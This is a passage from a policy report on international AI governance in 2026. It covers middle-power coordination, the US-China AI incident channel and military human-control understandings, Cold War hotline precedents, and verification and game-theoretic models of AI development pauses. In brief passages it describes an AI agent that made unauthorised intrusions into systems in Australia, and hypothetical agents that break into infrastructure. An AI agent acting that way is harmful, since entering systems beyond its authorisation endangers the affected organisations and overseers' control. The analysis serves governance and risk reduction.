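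Acting together would spread the harm from retaliation. Suppose five supplier states would each gain 3 points from safer AI, but American retaliation would take away 10. A state that acted alone would end up 7 points worse off. If all five shared the loss equally, each would lose 2 points and still come out 1 ahead. But such a small net gain would make the group easy to split. If success requires all five, Washington could break it up by offering one member something worth more than 1 point, such as better access to chips.

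The EU has a legal tool for sharing such costs, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Since the end of 2023 it has allowed the EU to respond jointly, with tariffs or limits on services, when another state puts economic pressure on a member. Some governments wanted to use it in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. He dropped the threat four days later, but falling markets and talks with NATO's secretary-general may have influenced him more than the prospect of EU retaliation.

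Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos that same week that middle powers must act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu." Amadori and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose an agreement that middle powers could begin without the superpowers and back with trade restrictions, which would carry more weight as each new member joined. This is the most ambitious version of the idea, and it would be most difficult for states that rely on American protection.

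### The cost of depending on the United States

The main objection to every form of middle-power pressure is that these states depend on the United States. American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market. Frontier-scale data centres outside China run mostly on American-designed chips, and many of the states that want common rules also rely on American weapons and intelligence. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to influence the Ukrainian position on peace talks. After seeing this, a government may hesitate to fine OpenAI even if nobody has threatened that government.

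Europe is trying to reduce its dependence, but slowly. The EU estimates that "tech sovereignty" would require at least €500 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. It is mobilising about €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres. A dispute among member states over the next long-term budget has delayed that plan, and the EU will probably miss its goal of doubling its share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, as The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* reports. The new centres would also have to buy most of their chips from American designers, at least at first.

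Many governments are in both camps. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September and joined the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains in November, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). This is a reasonable hedge, but these states are unlikely to cut off American developers while negotiating for secure access to American technology.

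AI developers also depend on other states to some extent. They want European customers, and many want test results from a body that the public trusts more than it trusts them. Britain's AI Security Institute has gained unusual access to unreleased American models because it is good at testing them. Yet the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026, CNA reports. A month later Britain and Norway agreed to share methods for testing AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway can learn those methods from British experts, but it would still need the developer's consent, and possibly the American government's, to use them on an unreleased American model.

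## Agreements between the United States and China alone

Other governments can share tests and incident reports among themselves, but they cannot decide what the United States and China tell each other. In 2026 the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, even as the United States kept rejecting global rules. The American government says they also agreed to keep people involved in major military action.

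### Why rivals make narrow deals

A deal between the United States and China needs only those two governments to agree, and some dangers threaten both of them. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack and retaliate, which neither government wants. A quick warning would make that mistake less likely without improving or slowing either side's models, so the leading state would keep its lead. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favours incident reporting and risk management protocols over closer technical work for the same reason.

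Sending a warning has a price, because it may embarrass the sender or reveal how its systems work. Put that price at 1 point. Suppose the other side would mistake the incident for an attack 10% of the time without a warning and 2% of the time with one. If the resulting confrontation would cost the sender *L* points, the warning is worth sending when

(0.10 − 0.02) × L ≥ 1, which means L ≥ 12.5.

If the rival distrusts warnings, so that a warning lowers the chance of a mistake only to 8%, *L* must be at least 50. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that distrustful governments will report only their most serious incidents, even if more reports would make both safer.

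Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal for a warning channel left out chip export controls. This kept the channel separate from the two countries' largest dispute over AI. It also meant the United States did not offer the concession China most wanted, which it might have traded for deeper commitments.

### The record from 2024 to December 2026

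President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round. But in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this agreement in their published accounts of the meeting.

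Talks resumed under Trump, who met Xi three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by stability. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry had confirmed a formal dialogue on AI would take place. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks.

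The first dialogue took place only in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Some Chinese commentators had questioned Washington's motive in July, saying it wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

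Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange planned by November, as quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel on 26 September and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

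The leaders described their aims differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump's public position did not match his Treasury secretary's diplomacy.

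The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rule. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication on the safety risks of AI and for human control of it, but the account does not mention military operations. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

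Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. The four points in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. The three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, but did not add the 2024 commitment to human control over nuclear decisions. Including it would have committed Russia too.

| Understanding | American account | Chinese account |
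|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Government talks on AI (2026) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" (September 2026) | Both leaders agreed to it | Global Times still wrote "artificial intelligence" in November |
| Human involvement in major military action (November 2026) | Both leaders agreed to it, according to Bessent | General call for human control of AI |

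As of early December, the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi may meet for a fourth time, had not yet taken place. It was scheduled for 14 and 15 December. The United States had cut back the agenda and presented the summit as a backdrop for that meeting, according to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026). It also invited no heads of international organisations, including the UN, according to *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (The National, 2026). Any progress on AI there would therefore probably come from the two presidents rather than the G20 as a group.

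### How much the military understanding requires

The November understanding covers more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but its terms are vague. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If a general approves an air campaign and software then selects 500 targets without further review, the campaign would comply only if approving the whole operation is enough. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

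On the looser reading, the understanding changes almost nothing, because neither government is known to be planning to let software start a war. The greater danger may be that officers approve whatever a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He added that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A useful agreement would therefore have to specify which decisions people must make and give them enough time and information to reject a machine's recommendations.

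### What an incident channel needs

There is little sign that the incident channel has started working. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Global Times account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the channel. The governments may have made progress in private, but they have not announced several things that a working channel would need.

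The channel's most basic requirement is information from companies. Lee and Hedlin argue that developers in both countries do not currently give their governments the information it would need. Some American states require incident reports, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House accord with leading companies does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report breaches and attacks, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce its recommendations.

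China's government has broad authority over its companies, and its cyberspace regulator already requires security tests and records that make models traceable. But China has no specialised central body like the American testing centre, CAISI. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the cyberspace regulator set the reporting rules while technical institutes develop and check the tests. For the United States, they recommend making tests of frontier models compulsory and having an industry body or government agency choose and pay auditors. Each country could make these changes without waiting for the other. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) also recommends "AI safety in parallel" as a modest but vital path.

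A duty to report incidents would not be enough if companies noticed them as late as OpenAI noticed the June breach in Australia. If that agent had entered a Chinese government site instead, even an excellent hotline could not have carried a warning in time to prevent a misunderstanding. The hotline therefore also depends on companies monitoring their agents while they run.

The governments must then decide which incidents to report, a question the September announcement left open (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Specialists interviewed by VOA suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would include an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such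 as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

A low threshold could produce too many warnings, given how many organisations OpenAI alone had to notify in 2026. A high threshold would miss small intrusions that look like preparation for an attack. The governments could exchange routine reports and reserve immediate alerts for incidents that the other side might mistake for an attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident that affects nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

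Triolo expects that each country would need dedicated technical staff to judge these cases and distinguish a runaway agent from a deliberate attack made to look like one. CAISI is an obvious place for the American team, while China would have to choose an agency or create a new one.

These staff would also need rules for handling secret information. A warning could give the time of the incident, the affected network, whether the agent is still active and how to recognise its traffic, without describing the model. Even this might reveal a secret test or a weak point in a network. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well each side protects sensitive information.

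A hotline between the two governments needs someone with authority to answer it at any hour. An article in Lawfare describes two hypothetical crises. In one, an American drone in the South China Sea loses contact with its swarm. In the other, a third country's AI system accumulates money on stock markets while trying to break into critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to respond together in the second case, so a hotline between junior officials who had to wait for permission would be of little use.

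### The hotline of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how dangerous slow communication could be. One of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It carried typed messages rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested it every hour.

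The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, American aircraft flew towards it, and Soviet commanders could have misread the flights. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing. An AI channel would have much the same purpose, since it would let one government explain an alarming event before the other reacted.

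The hotline did not oblige either government to report anything. A separate agreement of September 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. That wording is a good model for AI because it covers events that the sender does not yet understand. The United States and China have announced a channel but have not published any similar duty to use it.

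### The naval agreement of 1972

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed one another, and some ships collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required crews to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks. The two navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and met almost every year to review what had gone wrong.

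Serious incidents became less frequent. The agreement broadly held during the Middle East war of October 1973, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had large fleets in the Mediterranean, and the reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (Sean Lynn-Jones, 1985) attributes this success to the navies' shared interest in safety and the professional, low-profile way they handled complaints. The agreement also did not limit the size or missions of either fleet, so neither side had to give up an advantage.

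Naval officers could make the agreement work because they commanded the crews. Most frontier AI agents belong to companies, so an equivalent review would have to include the companies' security staff. Without them, officials might agree on sensible rules that the companies had not built into their systems.

### The aircraft collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. The two countries had set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998, and their armed forces had agreed to regular talks on maritime safety the same year. But in the first hours after the collision, American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. China held the crew for 11 days, until the American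 government wrote in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission.

The equipment was adequate, but Beijing wanted to decide how it would explain the collision before talking, and it had little reason to hurry while it held the crew. China also had less interest than the United States in making encounters safer. American planes regularly flew near China, but Chinese planes did not fly near the United States. China wanted the American flights to stop, and rules that made them safer could have made them look legitimate. In the Cold War, by contrast, the American and Soviet navies followed each other's ships closely, so both gained from restraint.

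AI incidents look more like the naval case in this respect, because agents from either country can enter the other's systems. But China has continued to show displeasure by cancelling or refusing military contacts. It cancelled maritime safety talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and its defence minister refused an American call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024.

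Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless model a standing dialogue on AI on those maritime talks. They argue that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The interruptions weaken this argument, but both sides did return to the talks, which gives it some support. A standing dialogue seems worth having so that the two countries can agree on terms and get to know each other's experts. A separate emergency line should stay open when political talks stop.

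### A first step or a substitute

Some narrow agreements between rivals have spread to other countries. The Soviet Union made naval agreements with Britain, France and other American allies in the late 1980s. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also grew out of a bargain between two powers. According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei described a similar sequence to the UN Security Council in September 2026. States would first agree on small measures, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then learn to verify one another's promises, and then build a global alert system.

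A bilateral deal can also give the two states less reason to accept wider rules. Suppose a global reporting system would bring the United States benefits worth 10 points and burdens worth 6, so that it would gain by joining. If a channel with China already provided 7 of those 10 points, the global system would add only 3, and the burdens would outweigh the added benefit. This is most likely when the two powers care mainly about threats to themselves.

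Excluded states have good reason to worry about that. The June breach happened in Australia, and a channel that covered only American and Chinese systems would not have warned the Australian government. Experts at Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, recognise that the rest of the world has a strong interest in the talks. They also say China has not set out a clear public agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion.

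Other governments also fear that the leading powers will use safety as a reason to deny them technology, a danger Pakistan's foreign minister raised at the Security Council. The concern is reasonable, because Bessent's proposed protocol to keep powerful models from criminals or terrorists might also restrict the open models that poorer countries use. The joint declaration in Shenzhen added to the suspicion by warning international courts against abusing their jurisdiction. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told The Korea Times.

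The United States and China could reduce these objections, while giving up little, by publishing their definition of a serious incident and their form for reporting one. Singapore and its partners could then use the same form in their proposed trial. The United States and China could also promise to warn any country affected by an incident. These steps would make it easier for other states to join later, though they would not give those states a say in the terms.

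### Dependence on two leaders

The talks since 2024 have depended heavily on the presidents. Biden's dialogue stopped after one meeting, and more than two years passed before officials held another. Trump and Xi have made faster progress because they met often in 2026, but a quarrel between them could stop it just as quickly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

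Analysts also disagree about what to seek next. McGuire wants agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. A Brookings commentary criticises this approach. If McGuire is right that the two countries can agree on little more for now, his proposal will probably have to wait. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a discussion of how each government sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

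The Republican Party suffered setbacks in the midterm elections of November 2026. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that these had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. The setbacks need not threaten the channel directly, since Trump set it up without a vote in Congress and remains president until January 2029. His successor could also end it without a vote.

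Congress could affect its value sooner. A law that required developers to report serious incidents would give American officials information to pass on. Some Democrats, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, want much stricter measures. Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Congress could also limit contact with China, as it did in 2011 when it barred NASA from most direct co-operation with Beijing. Similar restrictions on CAISSI would keep the American experts who understand the models from speaking to their Chinese counterparts.

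## Verification and how long an agreement can hold

A warning channel can work between governments that barely trust each other, but a promise to hold back frontier AI also requires a way to check that the other side is keeping it. Trump's adviser David Sacks thinks the US has no way to check this with China. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. He contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

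In May Sacks said it was worth exploring talks with Beijing on common interests, such as keeping dangerous models from "rogue actors" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*), but he objects to slowing down. In June he put the American lead at only six to nine months (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he said that China "will race ahead" if the United States pauses (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He was predicting what China would do, which is a separate question from whether anyone could detect it.

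A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. Verification can miss some violations, but it has to detect breakouts often enough and early enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. Whether it can depends on how much inspectors can see and how long the other state has to react once they find a breakout.

### What inspectors would check

Most proposals concentrate on chips, which take up space, use electricity and come from a few factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), starts from countries' declarations of how they use their chips. If China declared that a data centre with 50,000 chips was used in March to answer customers' questions, inspectors would have to confirm that the chips did this work, that they did nothing else in the time left over, and that China had no undeclared data centre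 elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds the need to check that test results are authentic, since a government could test a safe model and then use a different one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close each is to being used. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the smallest data centre that each detection method can find. The table combines both papers' findings with Baker and colleagues' assessment.

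| Method | What it could show | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Ready | Misses chips that developers own |
| Site inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Ready | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Power meters | How hard a site is working | Ready for rough checks | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
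| Satellites | Where large data centres are | Ready above about 10 megawatts | Poor at finding small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Ready | Depend on people's willingness to talk |
| Chip registry and location checks | Where each chip is | Needs engineering | Older chips may be missing from the records |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether a cluster ran only what its owner declared | Needs research | Both sides must trust the device |
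| Chips that count their own operations | How much computing a training run used | Needs research | Takes years to develop and spread |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run produced a given model | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
| Off-switches in chips | Nothing, but could stop unlicensed use | Needs research | Gives power to whoever holds the switch |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Even some methods that already work have been tested only under easy conditions. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's activity with 95% accuracy when the operator co-operates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

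Location checks look more promising. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become widespread. If the work began in January 2027, they would come into general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Any earlier agreement would have to rely mostly on inspectors, power meters and devices added to existing chips. Engineers are still developing those devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to track all the data entering and leaving a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust.

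### How small a hidden project can be

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. Satellites can usually pick it out because its cooling towers look out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed only four, all of them smaller. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and an installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

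These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. At the same power per chip, the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model would draw only about two megawatts, well below what satellites reliably find. A secret run of that size would not match the largest training runs of 2026, but the computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling.

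Sales records can help account for chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smuggling makes these counts less certain, particularly for China. Because so few factories make advanced chips, a registry could keep the number of untraced chips from growing, but it would be harder to account for those already hidden when an agreement begins.

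Limits on research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the improved methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s, an amount that no known technique could reliably detect. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger cluster.

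Until it did, verification would depend on people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could matter to frontier development, few enough to interview. He lists 28 possible measures, including inspections at short notice and rewards for whistleblowers. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, which shows that rewards can bring people forward where the law protects them. Whistleblowers in a closed state run a much greater risk, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher therefore suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a legal precedent for international inspections. It lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

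### Why openness can be dangerous

Rivals could save the cost of an arms race by agreeing to stop it, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this mainly to the need for monitoring. A state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but what it reveals may also help the rival to attack it. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely reveal enough to reassure its rival.

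After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq wanted access to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein from coups. American intelligence used the inspections to listen in on those services, and when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, the targets included units that guarded him. He therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after most of the weapons were gone.

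AI makes this problem worse in some ways. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is hardest when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is widely used in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look more closely, and they see more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Both conditions apply to AI chips. Inspectors with access to a model's weights might also be able to copy them, whereas they could not take away a missile they had inspected.

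But a computer can prove something about its work without revealing all of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would prove one state's compliance to another while protecting both sides' most important secrets. In one proposal, chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model in training, a short code that reveals nothing about the model. The developer later gives the full records to a separate cluster that both sides guard. The cluster repeats a few randomly chosen parts of the training and reports only whether the results match the fingerprints. Inspectors would learn little about how to build the model. They would also learn less about military targets than nuclear inspectors would have in 1946, because satellites already show where the largest data centres are.

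Hardware-enabled guarantees would go further. A small processor, sealed in a case with the AI chip, would monitor the chip's work and could block tasks that broke agreed rules. But whoever makes the device could build in a back door. In *Part III* of their report on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Each side could also build the sealed cases for the other's chips, so that the maker would want the case to be as secure as possible.

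They also propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. This makes sampling useful against secret training, which needs many chips, but weak against theft, since a single compromised device may be enough to leak a model.

With the methods available in 2026, AI probably worsens the conflict between openness and security, because inspectors would need close access to valuable code and the people who write it. AI could become easier to verify than many weapons if the hardware methods work, but nobody has yet shown that these methods would withstand a government determined to cheat.

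### How long a leader can pause

Detecting a breakout helps only if the other state can still respond before the breakout becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the time available to respond changes during a pause. The paper is partly a test of Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

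Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and advances in two ways, through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap closes. If *G* is the gap, *δ* the share closed by copying each month and *a* the monthly progress from the follower's own research, a follower catches a leader that has stopped after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

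In a simplified version of Gan's numbers, the leader is 100 units ahead. A follower that keeps pace six months behind covers 16.7 units a month, about 13.3 by copying and 3.4 through its own research. If the leader pauses, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. With half the gap left, copying adds only 6.7 units a month, and the follower's total speed falls to about 10. Near the end, its speed is close to the 3.4 units a month from its own research. It therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

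A leader could use this time to pause alone, but for no longer than 12 months. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same and the pause can last longer. Gan assumes, however, that companies keep adding chips during the pause and that computing power doubles every six months. The later a follower secretly restarted its research, the more chips it would have and the less time it would need to catch up. It would need 12 months if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated a year into the pause, and 5.7 months after two years. If detection took ten months, it would catch cheating at the start of the pause in time, but not cheating that began a year later.

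### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then asks whether both countries would want to keep the agreement. In the main case, each gets 2.5 points if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without a timely answer gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. If monitoring finds the breakout in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0. With a probability *P* of timely detection, holding back is at least as good as cheating if

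2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − P) + 1.0P, which means P ≥ 32%.

The shorter the window, the more intensive monitoring has to be to reach 32%. If monitoring would turn up a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month and the window is *w* months, the required rate is *m* = 0.383/*w*. Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring. Neither will pay more than 1.5 points, which is what it gains when both hold back instead of racing. The agreement can therefore hold only if

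27 × 0.383/w ≤ 1.5, which means w ≥ 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from co-operating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Gan also tests other assumptions for a planned three-year pause:

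| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes co-operation safer, so each country gains more from it and has less reason to cheat. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. The agreement would then last longer than in the main case, even if the burden of monitoring were up to 27% higher. Halving that burden in effect lets the agreement last until the planned restart, because a country that began cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the pause ended. If the burden doubles,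 enough monitoring takes away 1.72 points on the first day, which is more than either country gains.

A detection rate of 32% makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68% of the time. A cautious leader might want to limit that chance to 10%. By Gan's formula, monitoring that closely would cost about 5.2 points even at the start, more than three times what the agreement is worth to either country. For the agreement to be worthwhile, monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes. Part of the disagreement with Sacks may therefore be about how much certainty is enough.

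### Why closer rivals need more monitoring

A follower that depends on copying slows down as it approaches a paused leader, but one that relies on its own research does not, which leaves less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and in Gan's main case no agreement could start, though one could if monitoring cost half as much.

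When countries have equally capable models, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan's agreement can hold for 12.4 months if it takes 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but it cannot start if six months are enough.

Epoch AI estimated the American lead at about seven months and Sacks at six to nine, so Gan's six months is a reasonable starting point. The assumption about copying is much less certain. In the main case, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, but Gan derived this figure from a scenario rather than measuring it. If Chinese developers rely more on their own research, the window is shorter.

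This also gives Washington a reason to keep its chip controls and protect its models during a pause. Halving the rate of copying would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. If Washington offered China chips in return for signing, it might get an agreement that did not last as long.

### How far to trust the numbers

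The dates show how the parts of the problem fit together, but they are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and several of the risks from an AI Futures Project example, and chose the value of winning and the cost of monitoring without evidence. In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the leader always has 12 months to cheat before the follower loses its chance to respond. If that period also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may hold only until month 12.4.

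Gan counts a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. In Gan's model, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake a leader that paused for the full three years, but the leader would then restart and still reach the highest level of AI first. The breakout therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for example because the follower could use it to attack or coerce its rival. Otherwise, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

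The results also depend on how dangerous a race is, and a higher risk doesn't always make an agreement easier to enforce. The main case assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario behind the model implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less dangerous. At a risk of 28%, it could hold for only a few days, because co-operation would be worth less.

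Gan's model also leaves out the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because its monitoring costs money but exposes no secrets. An agreement can start only if monitoring costs no more than about 1.74 times the amount assumed in the main case. If each country thought exposing its secrets was as bad as paying for the monitoring, the total burden would be twice the assumed amount, which is above that limit, and no agreement could start.

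### Limiting hardware as well

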